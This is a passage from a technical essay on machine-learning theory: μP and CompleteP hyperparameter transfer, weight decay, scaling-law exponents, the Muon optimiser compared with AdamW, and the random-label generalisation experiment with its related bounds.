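The input weights need a different rule. Each hidden unit adds up a fixed number of inputs however wide the layer is, so their learning rate can stay the same. But a step moves each h in the direction that its own output weight favours, so these changes add up too. If every h changes by c, the output changes by about cnσ, which stays constant only if the output weights start at size 1/n instead of 1/√n. In deeper networks, the rules are:

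| Weights | Starting size | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | Same at every width | Same at every width |
| Between two hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/n |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | 1/n | 1/n |

No single learning rate works for all three rows. If engineers lower it to suit the wide layers, a large language model hardly learns its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens.

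The argument needs only elementary probability, but making it rigorous took a series of papers about infinitely wide networks. An automated prover could have shortened that work. However, *Tensor Programs V* gave the rule for Adam with an informal argument and left the proof to a later paper, so engineers could use the rule before anyone had proved it. Yang, Simon and Bernstein later derived μP with elementary linear algebra in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023). The decisive step seems to have been requiring updates to have the same effect at every width.

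### The GPT-3 test

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used the version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that has 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The researchers built a small proxy with a width of 256 and about 40 million weights. They trained it 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion, and 101 of these runs diverged. Then they copied the best settings to the full model and trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is proportional to weights times tokens, so as a fraction of the full run the search cost

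40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

or 7% in the paper's rounding. The same trials on the full-size model would have cost about as much as eleven full runs.

The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a copy trained with GPT-3's original settings. On most tests it did about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights, which would be a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 2. But the new model differed from the copy in more than its settings. It encoded token positions differently, though the researchers had meant to give the copy the same encoding. It also used more precise arithmetic, because training had kept diverging at the lower precision.

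A fairer test in the same paper used a small translation model and gave both methods the same compute for tuning. That was enough to try five settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median score for translation quality was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. At the 25th percentile the scores were 33.62 and 35.27, so transfer helped most when the search was unlucky.

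Nobody fully understands why transfer works so well. The theory describes networks much wider than real ones. Small proxies are useful because the best learning rate settles at widths where the loss is still well above the large model's, and *Tensor Programs V* could not explain why this happens. A 2024 analysis cited in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) may help explain transfer. It found that the sharpness of the loss is nearly the same at all widths under μP, and at the edge of stability the sharpness is tied to the learning rate.

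Theorists have begun to prove results about how quickly the best learning rate settles as networks get wider. The question is fairly precise, so it would suit an automated prover. Engineers could use the answer to decide how small a proxy model to tune, but in the GPT-3 test a smaller proxy could have saved at most the compute used for the search, which was 7% of the compute used for pretraining.

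### Making networks deeper

Width is only one way to enlarge a network. A Transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output F(x) to a running list of numbers x. With K blocks, engineers can shrink every contribution by a power of K:

x ← x + F(x)/K^α

At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are unrelated, so their sum grows as √K, and α must be at least ½ to stop x from growing with depth. In 2023 Yang and co-authors argued that no value of α allowed true transfer across depth and that ½ worked best in practice, but in 2024 another group favoured 1 for very deep networks.

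Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the two values on Transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed put only with α = 1, and they named the resulting set of rules CompleteP. Their explanation is easiest to see in a toy block that multiplies its input by two weights, u and w. If a step changes both weights by δ, the product becomes

(u + δ)(w + δ) = uw + δ(u + w) + δ²

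The changes in different blocks are correlated, so over K blocks the δ(u + w) terms add up to an effect proportional to K × K^(−α) × δ. To keep this constant, δ must be proportional to K^(α−1). The δ² terms then add up to an effect proportional to K^(α−1), which is the same at every depth if α is 1. If α is ½, it falls as 1/√K, so it is one-eighth as large in a network with 64 times as many blocks. Very deep networks with α = ½ therefore train almost as if each block were linear in its weights, and settings that suit a shallow network may not suit them.

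For models with 1.5 billion non-embedding weights, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than μP when the network had its best shape, and 34.4% less when it had 179 layers. These are compute-equivalent gains of 1.13 and 1.52. The rules with α = ½ did worse than μP in both cases. These figures come from a scaling curve fitted to only three model sizes, though they span a factor of 256 in compute.

A theorist could have found the δ² argument before anyone ran these experiments, but Dey and colleagues formulated their criterion after the results had favoured α = 1. The 2023 argument was a heuristic, and it supported the wrong value. Theory narrowed the choice of α to a range, and researchers then used experiments to choose a value within it.

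The rules for depth are less settled than those for width. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a learning rate that is inversely proportional to effective depth to the power 3/2, so quadrupling that depth divides the rate by eight. They report that experiments on several architectures confirm this. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether settings transfer across depth at all.

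### Rescaling weights and the effective learning rate

Hyperparameter transfer means that networks of different widths share the same best settings. It is approximate, and researchers have to train networks to confirm it. Rescaling invariance, by contrast, is an exact property of a single network. Many layers pass their results through a normalisation step, which divides a list of numbers by its typical size. Multiplying all the weights just before this step by 10 makes the results ten times larger, but the normalisation divides the 10 out, so the output stays the same.

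But the rescaled network learns more slowly. An Adam step of size η makes less difference to weights of size 10 than to weights of size 1. If R is the typical size of the weights, the effective learning rate is η/R. For plain gradient descent it is η/R², because multiplying the weights by 10 also makes their gradient ten times smaller.

R changes during training. Rescaling the weights has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights, and Adam's steps roughly are too. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step then raises R² by about η². If nothing counteracts this, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. Engineers usually add weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is a small constant. This lowers R² by about 2ηλR². The two effects balance when R² = η/(2λ), and the effective learning rate is then

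η/R = √(2ηλ)

Late in training, therefore, only the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ matters. Quadrupling η without changing λ only doubles the effective learning rate.

A network can have this invariance without hyperparameter transfer. The Transformers studied in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* keep their weights at a fixed length, yet their best learning rate did not transfer until the researchers changed how they scaled it.

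### Evidence against the standard explanation

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind the 1/n rule, that the effects of an update add up instead of cancelling. In language models of different widths, with up to a billion weights, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that engineers compute each update from a large batch of text. When the batch is large relative to the model's width, the update no longer lines up closely with any single input.

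From then on, a wide network needs the same effective learning rate as a narrow one. If a network is made 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the effective learning rate, √(2ηλ), falls by a factor of four and the wide network changes too slowly. Independent weight decay, a variant that several groups had already found to work better, multiplies λ by 16, so the effective learning rate stays the same. Good transfer therefore requires weight decay that eventually cancels μP's scaling of the learning rate.

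Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP helps mainly by making wide networks take smaller steps early in training. They could get most of the same benefit from a stronger warm-up, the initial period when engineers gradually raise the learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs require adjusting the weight decay.

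This makes μP a weaker example for premise 3, that better theory yields better methods. The theory led researchers to a useful rule, and without it they might have searched much longer. But the explanation covers only a short part of training and, as with the edge of stability, researchers needed measurements to discover this limit. The theorems about infinitely wide networks were correct, but the real networks weren't wide enough for them to apply.

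Laboratories seem to use methods of this kind. Kosson and colleagues list Falcon and Cohere's models among those whose published recipes include a variant of μP. For other companies the evidence is indirect. Meta used an internal technique, MetaP, for Llama 4, and configuration files suggest that xAI's Grok-2 used μP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI. None of this shows what companies do with their newest models. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* mentions tests on ordinary Transformers with up to 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

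### Where scaling exponents come from

Engineers can use rules like μP to decide how to train a larger model, but these rules don't predict how good it will be. A theory that did would have to predict the exponents in the scaling law. Theorists can derive these exponents for kernel models, which only learn how to combine a fixed set of features, as do the very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training.

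Mathematicians split the function that the model has to learn into independent components and order them from the easiest for the model to the hardest. Suppose that component k adds k^(−1−r) to the loss until the model has learned it. With D examples, a kernel model can learn roughly the first D components. The loss from the rest is

(D+1)^(−1−r) + (D+2)^(−1−r) + … ≈ D^(−r)/r

This is a power law with exponent r. If r is ½, the loss is about 0.2 with 100 examples and about 0.02 with 10,000.

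A similar calculation gives the exponent for training time. For gradient descent, each component is a separate bowl, as in the edge-of-stability calculation. If bowl k has curvature k^(−a), gradient descent reaches the bottom in a number of steps proportional to k^a. After t steps it has learned the components up to about k = t^(1/a), so the loss falls as t^(−r/a). A power law in the data thus becomes a power law in the loss. Simon and colleagues point out that such power laws are common in images, sound and text.

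Real networks can do better because they learn features. Suppose the target is a cubic function of a single weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. There are about 167 million cubic terms in 1,000 variables, and a kernel model that treats all inputs alike has to learn which ones matter. A network that learns the right weighted sum then only has to fit a cubic in one variable. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on problems of this type. They also cite a 2025 analysis of a solvable model in which feature learning improves the scaling law itself. In the formulas above, feature learning can raise r by moving the important components to the front, or lower a by speeding up the slow ones.

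*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the shape of the scaling law for language. It starts from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is a power of its rank among the most common words. The next step is Heaps' law, under which the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length. The paper then assumes that the amount of information in a text follows a similar power law, and the scaling law follows from this. Because each step's assumptions are explicit, an automated prover could check or strengthen the argument. But the paper does not determine the values of the exponents, which engineers need.

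Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict an exponent from two measurements on text. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. A rough argument shows how these can fix the exponent. If the correlation fades as distance to the power −β, and random noise in a sample of D tokens is about 1/√D, a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If the avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as context length to the power −γ, the reducible loss falls as

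D^(−γ/(2β))

With β = 1 and γ = 0.4, which are invented values, the exponent is 0.2.

Cagnetta and colleagues report that their formula's predictions closely match the exponents they measured when they trained models of two designs, GPT-2 and LLaMA, from scratch. The formula has no adjustable constants, which makes the match much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. The evidence is still narrow, because the theory covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance, and they tested it on two collections of text, simple stories and Wikipedia articles. Simon and colleagues count the work as progress, but say that no framework yet predicts exponents reliably across realistic data and architectures.

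### Whether a proof could improve an exponent

A proof can help engineers improve an exponent if the exponent's formula contains something they can change. In the rough argument for text, the exponent depends only on the language's statistics and the noise in a finite sample. If a theorem confirmed this for all architectures, companies would know that they could change the exponent only by changing the text. That would spare them a fruitless search for a better architecture, much as a limit on step-size schedules spares them a search for a better schedule.

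Such a theorem would need assumptions about how the network learns, for instance that it picks up distant context from correlations between pairs of tokens. These assumptions are probably the most useful thing a proof about exponents could offer, because an engineer could look for ways to violate them. The proof wouldn't show how to do that.

In kernel models, the exponents depend on the features, and therefore on the architecture. The best features under this formula are those that put most of the target into the first few components. But choosing them requires knowing a lot about the target in advance, and engineers train networks because they lack that knowledge.

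Researchers disagree about how much room for improvement there is. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) is subtitled *If Exponents Are Fixed, Time to Understand Coefficients*. If exponents are fixed, theory can improve only the coefficients, and the gains from doing so have been modest so far. But Gundlach and colleagues measured a steeper compute exponent for Transformers than for LSTMs, and Simon and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 suggesting that exponents may depend on the architecture and the optimiser. Both views could be right if modern Transformers already share an exponent that older designs didn't reach.

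### What a finished theory would save

Theory already lets engineers replace some large experiments with small ones. When a network with a width of 8,192 diverged during training, *Tensor Programs V* translated its settings to a width of 256 and got the same failure. The small copy showed that training had failed because some numbers in the attention layers had grown too large. In another project, the same researchers reproduced the instability of a 6-billion-weight model in one with 100 million weights, and retuned the small model to fix it.

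Transfer also makes comparisons between designs fairer. Kaplan and colleagues recommended networks about 100 times as wide as they are deep, but they used the standard rules, which put deep networks at a disadvantage. In experiments by Dey and colleagues, networks with 1.5 billion weights came within 1% of the best loss at width-to-depth ratios as low as 11.8 under CompleteP, but only at 38.7 or above under μP. Engineers may have rejected some designs in the past only because they tested them with the wrong settings.

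If a theory gave the best settings for any model without a search, it would directly save the compute used for the search, which was 7% of a training run's compute in the GPT-3 test. Better settings would add to this saving. CompleteP's 1.13-fold gain over μP at the best shape is probably a better guide to how much they would add than the nearly twofold gain over GPT-3's original settings, because laboratories that use transfer already have much of the larger gain.

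Predicting exponents could save much more, but the predictions would have to be very accurate. Suppose the true exponent for compute is 0.05 and the theory is off by 0.005. A laboratory that extrapolates from a small run to one with 10,000 times the compute would misjudge the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 10,000^(0.005/0.05), or about 2.5. That error is larger than most of the individual improvements the laboratory would want to compare, so the laboratory would still need some fairly large runs to choose between them. It could rule out a method with a much worse exponent without such runs.

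## Optimisers derived from theory

Rules for hyperparameter transfer set how far the weights move at each step, but the optimiser also determines the direction. In 2024 Keller Jordan and several collaborators published Muon, an optimiser whose update direction follows from a short piece of mathematics. Companies have since used it to train very large language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. This makes Muon one of the best cases for premise 3, that better theory yields better methods. The most careful comparisons put its saving over AdamW, the standard optimiser, at a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, and researchers disagree about whether the saving lasts as models grow.

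### What AdamW does

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the weight's current gradient, each step updates them by

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and then changes the weight by

w ← w − ηm/√v − ηλw

The last term is weight decay. With β₁ = 0.9, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients, and √v reflects the typical gradient size over a somewhat longer period. A weight whose gradient is always 5 and one whose gradient is always 0.005 therefore both move by about η per step. A weight whose gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1 hardly moves, because m stays near zero while v stays at 1.

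Without the averaging, m/√v is always +1 or −1, so every weight moves by exactly η (apart from weight decay), as on Adam's first step. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) notes that this gives each layer a step of the same size even when gradients differ greatly between layers, and suggests this may be why Adam does better than plain gradient descent on language models.

### Deriving Muon's update

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, showed that several optimisers follow one recipe, steepest descent, once their averages are switched off. Let W be a layer's table of weights, G its gradient and D a small change to W. Then

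L(W + D) ≈ L(W) + ⟨G, D⟩

where ⟨G, D⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This straight-line approximation fails for large changes, so the recipe limits the size of D to s and picks the D that lowers the approximation most. The answer depends on how we measure size. If the size of D is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the best D points along −G, which is gradient descent. If it is the largest entry, the best D moves every weight by s, which is AdamW without averages.

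The spectral norm, unlike those two measures, takes account of what the table does, which is to multiply a list of numbers. It is the largest factor by which a table can lengthen any list. If D has a spectral norm of at most s, then adding D to W changes the layer's output by at most s for every input of length 1.

To find the best D under this limit, write the gradient as its singular value decomposition, G = USVᵀ, or

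G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are input directions at right angles to each other, the u's are output directions at right angles to each other, and all have length 1. The singular values σ, which make up S, measure how strongly the gradient links each pair. Substituting this into the approximation gives

⟨G, D⟩ = σ₁(u₁ᵀDv₁) + σ₂(u₂ᵀDv₂) + …

Since D can't make any v longer than s, each bracket is at least −s, and the sum is at least −s(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The choice

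D = −sUVᵀ

makes every bracket exactly −s and has spectral norm s, so no permitted change does better. Muon makes this change, but with a running average of gradients in place of G.

Suppose the gradient's singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1. If both steps have spectral norm s, gradient descent moves the weights by s, s/10 and s/100 in the three directions, while Muon moves them by s in all three. The approximate loss falls by 10.1s with gradient descent and by 11.1s with Muon, so Muon's optimal step reduces it by only about 10% more. Muon's movement in the weakest direction, which is 100 times as large as gradient descent's, probably matters more. Jordan's group noticed that a few directions dominate the updates of older optimisers, and speculated that Muon helps with rare directions that are small but important for learning. But if a weak direction contains mostly noise, Muon amplifies that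 noise.

The recipe also doesn't determine the length of the step. A talk published by ELLIIT (2026), a Swedish research network, compares limiting the size of D with penalising it. The penalty gives the same direction but multiplies the step by the sum of the gradient's singular values, so steps shrink as the gradient does. Muon's steps shrink only when engineers lower the learning rate.

### Making it cheap

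Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would take far too long. Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration instead, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides the gradient by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

X ← aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Putting X = USVᵀ into the formula shows that U and V stay the same, while each singular value x becomes ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Small values grow about 3.4-fold per round until they catch up with the large ones:

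| | Strongest direction | Middle direction | Weakest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| After the division | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Round 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Round 2 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Round 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Round 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Round 5 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The values end up within 2% of each other, and although they aren't 1, the learning rate can compensate for that. In general the values are less close, but Jordan's group was surprised to find that anything from 0.7 to 1.3 did no harm.

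Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, put the optimiser's extra running time below 3%. For a model with 405 billion weights, Jordan estimated 0.5% more arithmetic. *Dion* (2025) objects that this estimate assumes no two chips repeat the same work, but the distributed version of Muon then in use could not avoid such repetition. Better engineering has since reduced the overhead. *MuonBP* processes blocks of each table separately much of the time, which raised training speed by 8% on a model with 8 billion weights. *Gram Newton-Schulz* rearranges the iteration to produce the same result up to twice as fast.

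### From AdaGrad to Shampoo to Muon

AdaGrad, a 2011 method from convex optimisation, divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. This sum only grows, so the steps keep shrinking. Later optimisers replaced the sum with a running average. Adam combined this average with momentum, and AdamW applied weight decay separately from the division.

AdaGrad also has a more ambitious version that tracks how the gradients of different weights vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this needs a table with a trillion entries. Shampoo, published in 2018, makes do with two tables of a million entries each. One, A, adds up GGᵀ over past steps, the other, B, adds up GᵀG, and the update is

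W ← W − ηA^(−1/4)GB^(−1/4)

Now drop the history, so that A and B contain only the current gradient. Then A is US²Uᵀ, and A^(−1/4) is US^(−1/2)Uᵀ. In the same way, B^(−1/4) is VS^(−1/2)Vᵀ. The update becomes

US^(−1/2) · S · S^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

times −η, which is the spectral-norm update again. For a singular value of 10, each side divides by √10, leaving 1. AdaGrad without history reduces each gradient entry to its sign, and Shampoo does the same thing to each direction. Another descendant, SOAP, finds Shampoo's directions and runs Adam along them.

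### What came from theory and what from trial runs

By Jordan's own account, the main ideas behind Muon came from theory. Bernstein had been posting about steepest descent under the spectral norm for months before Muon existed, and he and Newhouse had recommended Newton–Schulz iteration for computing Shampoo's update.

Experiments settled most of the rest. Jordan's group chose a, b and c with an ad hoc search. Nesterov's form of momentum worked slightly better than the ordinary form in every case they tried, and Muon worked better on attention layers when it treated three tables separately instead of joining them. They used AdamW for the first and last layers. A theory by Bernstein and others gives a reason to treat the first layer differently, but Jordan says the exception for the last layer is based only on experiments.

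The basic idea also predates Muon. Carlson and colleagues orthogonalised gradients (replaced USVᵀ with UVᵀ) in 2015. Tuddenham and colleagues did the same in 2022, and reported that well-tuned gradient descent with momentum beat their method. They orthogonalised each gradient before averaging, whereas Muon averages first, which Jordan's group found works better. The proof above takes only a few lines, so a lack of theorem-proving ability can't explain the nine years between Carlson's work and Muon. People still had to find a version that worked and a test that convinced others.

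The derivation also doesn't fully explain Muon's success. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* reports that SOAP improves the loss more per step than Muon, even though Muon follows the spectral norm more exactly. It attributes the gap to SOAP dividing by the gradient's typical size over time, as Adam does. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model and conclude that Muon succeeds because it guarantees a good step size, not because the spectral norm is the ideal measure. On the other hand, *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) tested equalising the singular values only partly (turning 10, 1 and 0.1 into about 3.2, 1 and 0.32, for example) and found that full equalisation was important for stable training.

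### Speed-runs and large models

Jordan distrusts papers about new optimisers because they often compare the new method with a badly tuned AdamW. He prefers speed-runs, which are public contests to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In October 2024, replacing AdamW with Muon made the record run in one such contest, the NanoGPT speed-run, 1.35 times as fast. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. Muon takes longer per step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much from the same text could have set a record by switching back.

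This is good evidence for small models and short runs. In the Parameter Golf contest, 623 of the 736 entries that name an optimiser use some form of Muon, according to *The Muon Optimizer*, a page on a personal site. This popularity is weaker evidence, because contestants copy each other.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train much larger models. Its researchers added weight decay, because the weights had grown too large for the number format, and rescaled the updates to match AdamW's typical size, as *AdaMuon* (2025) explains. They reported that Muon needed half as much compute as AdamW on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion weights. *MuonAll* (2025) says they then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It adds that Muon merely equalled AdamW when they fine-tuned another public model. Moonshot later used a variant of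 Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. These runs show that Muon works at that scale, but measuring how much compute it saved would require training the same model again with a well-tuned AdamW.

### Smaller gains after fair tuning

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, ran the comparison that Jordan thought most papers lacked. They tested eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, using one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. On the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss. They measured each optimiser's compute-equivalent gain over AdamW at the same model size.

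"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" reports that correcting only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training a model with about 100 million weights up to twice as efficient. Many papers had used that recipe as their baseline, so a claimed twofold gain could come entirely from a badly tuned baseline. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as efficient as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and the other methods that treat weights as matrices were about 1.3 times as efficient on models with up to 520 million weights, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, the model trained longest with Muon averaged 66.98 across ten benchmarks, against 67.15 with AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

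Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attributed the decline to settings that were poorly suited to the larger models. They worked out μP-style rules for each optimiser and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all saved a factor of about 1.4 on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the saving quickly vanished as models grew.

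This explanation is plausible, because these ratios are sensitive to tuning. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, a 2% error in the loss changes the estimated compute by about 40%. The 2025 benchmark extrapolated its settings for the 1.2-billion-weight models from smaller ones, and checked this extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. But 1.4 billion weights is small, and neither team tested the prediction for 7 billion.

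In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem, starting from the theory that weights settle at a steady size under weight decay. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of each table and of each update. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball saved 20–30% over AdamW, while ordinary Muon again saved about 10%. With Hyperball, the best learning rate drifted by a factor of only 1.4 as networks got wider or deeper, compared with 2 to 4 for the usual methods. Hyperball also lowered the loss of a model with 8 billion weights by 0.04 compared with AdamW. This last result is encouraging, but the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand, so it isn't the kind of fair test they called for in their first paper.

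*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) varied the length of training instead. Companies often train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. On models with 51 to 253 million weights, Muon's advantage over AdamW stayed roughly constant as training got longer, up to 256 times the recommended length for the smallest model. So Muon's advantage doesn't seem to depend on training length, and it probably doesn't depend on model size either if engineers choose the settings well.

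If Muon's 1.4-fold gain over AdamW is the same at every scale, it would cut the compute needed for a given result by 29%. That would save a lot of money on the largest runs, but it is a small part of the algorithmic progress that researchers have estimated. Gundlach and colleagues found no sign that AdamW's 1.67-fold gain over gradient descent with momentum changed with scale. Even if the two gains multiply fully, moving from gradient descent with momentum to Muon would reduce compute by a factor of only about 2.3.

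### What a theorem could still supply

Engineers would like to know the right norm for each layer. PyTorch, a software library many of them use, offers three ways to scale Muon's step. For a layer with A outputs and B inputs, Jordan's rule multiplies the step by √(A/B), but never by less than 1. Bernstein's rule drops that minimum, and Moonshot's uses 0.2√max(A, B). Under Jordan's rule, the step for a layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 is twice as large as the step for a layer that does the reverse. It is four times as large under Bernstein's rule and the same size under Moonshot's.

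More proofs about steepest descent won't show which norm to use, because the recipe works for every norm. Bernstein and Newhouse call the choice an art. A theorem could identify the best norm only by assuming something about the curvature of a real network's loss, which researchers would have to measure. If bad scaling explains the whole gap between 1.1-fold and 1.4-fold savings, a correct scaling rule would save about a fifth of the compute of a badly scaled Muon run. A laboratory that already scales its settings well would save much less.

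Convergence theorems for Muon have less practical value. Kim and Oh prove in *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* that the approximate version of Muon converges at the same rate as the exact one, up to a constant that approaches 1 very quickly as the number of Newton-Schulz rounds increases. This supports using only a few rounds, but Jordan's group had already found by experiment that five were enough.

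Companies could stop looking for faster optimisers once they came close to a proven limit on the speed-up. If theorists proved that no optimiser could be more than 1.5 times as fast as AdamW, for example, a laboratory already using one 1.4 times as fast would know that it could gain at most another 7%. AI has helped to prove such limits for convex functions, but a useful limit for networks would probably have to be based on the noise in the gradients. If the average gradient in some direction is a hundredth of the random variation between examples, any optimiser needs about 10,000 examples to determine reliably which way to move. Everett and Qiu cite a related result from Paquette and colleagues' 2026 analysis of a simple model. In that model, an idealised Muon has a square-root speed-up in directions where the signal is detectable above the noise at a given batch size, so about 100 steps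 might replace 10,000. In other directions it does no better than plain gradient descent.

Schedules that need no tuning look more promising. Everett and Qiu found that even the best way to lower the learning rate depends on the length of training. Linear decay worked better at the recommended length, and cosine decay worked better at eight times that length. The best averaging window for AdamW's squared gradients rose from 20 steps at the recommended length to 1,280 steps at 128 times that length. A formula for such choices would save some of the search, which took 7% as much compute as a training run in the GPT-3 test.

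One theory goes further and predicts a gain that grows with training length. Using a solvable model with power-law data, theorists derived a momentum schedule whose memory keeps growing during training, then built it into an Adam-style optimiser, ADANA. The theory predicts that if ADANA trains for f times the recommended length, AdamW needs a multiple proportional to f^(2−κ) to reach the same loss, where κ depends on the data. With κ = 0.85, which worked well in earlier experiments, ADANA's advantage grows as f^0.15, so it doubles when training gets 100 times longer. Everett and Qiu measured an exponent close to this prediction. ADANA started well behind Muon but overtook it in the longest runs.

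This is better evidence for premise 3 than Muon's constant factor. But Everett and Qiu's largest model had only 253 million weights, and they trained it for at most eight times the recommended length. They also had to add their own rule for shortening the memory near the end of training and use a special schedule for weight decay. Still, an automated prover could help with this kind of work, because "which momentum schedule makes the loss fall fastest in this model?" is a precise question. Engineers could then test the answer on small networks trained for a long time, which would take far less compute than using large ones.

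## Generalisation and the amount of data needed

A better optimiser lowers the training loss faster, but users need the model to do well on new data. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Explaining why this gap is often small was one of the main aims of classical learning theory. Developers have mostly trained large language models on each piece of text only once or a few times, which leaves hardly any gap to close. The gap matters much more for AI progress when companies run short of text and have to repeat it many times.

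### The random-label experiment

Neural networks are often large enough to memorise their training data, and a network that had only memorised would fail on anything new. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how easily networks memorise. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Then they trained ordinary image classifiers on it without changing any settings.

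A network with 1.65 million weights learned all the random labels, and training took only slightly longer than with the true ones. On new pictures it was right 10% of the time, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also learned all of them, and it was right on 86% of new pictures. Other networks fitted pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95% of the random labels.

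Engineers often use regularisation, meaning measures against memorising, such as weight decay or randomly cropping the pictures. Using both raised the network's accuracy on new pictures from 86% to 89%, so regularisation helped, but the network generalised well without it.

The experiment used the same network and training method with true and random labels, so any explanation of generalisation that depends only on those two must be wrong or incomplete. This rules out most classical explanations. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the networks in a class can fit random labels. If the networks can fit random labels perfectly, the theory gives no guarantee about new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the experiment, concludes that these networks generalise well although the class of functions they can learn isn't simple, even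 in an effective sense.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that training reaches zero loss even when there is nothing to learn, so a proof that an optimiser converges may reveal nothing about generalisation. This applies to many of the theorems that AI has helped to prove about gradient descent.

### What bounds now guarantee for language models

A bound can pass the random-label test if it depends on the particular network that training produced. Suppose somebody chooses a network before seeing the data. The chance that its error rate on n random examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). But training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every network it might have chosen. At most 2^L networks have a description of exactly L bits, so the chance that any of them is misleading by more than ε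 is at most 2^L × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea by replacing L with a measure of how surprising the trained network is under a probability distribution fixed in advance.

For Zhang and colleagues' network, storing 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each takes 53 million bits, and the square root comes to about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require compressing the network to about 1,400 bits, less than one bit per thousand weights. Memorising 50,000 random labels takes at least 166,000 bits, which makes the square root 1.07. The bound is therefore vacuous for random labels however well the network is compressed,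 as it should be.

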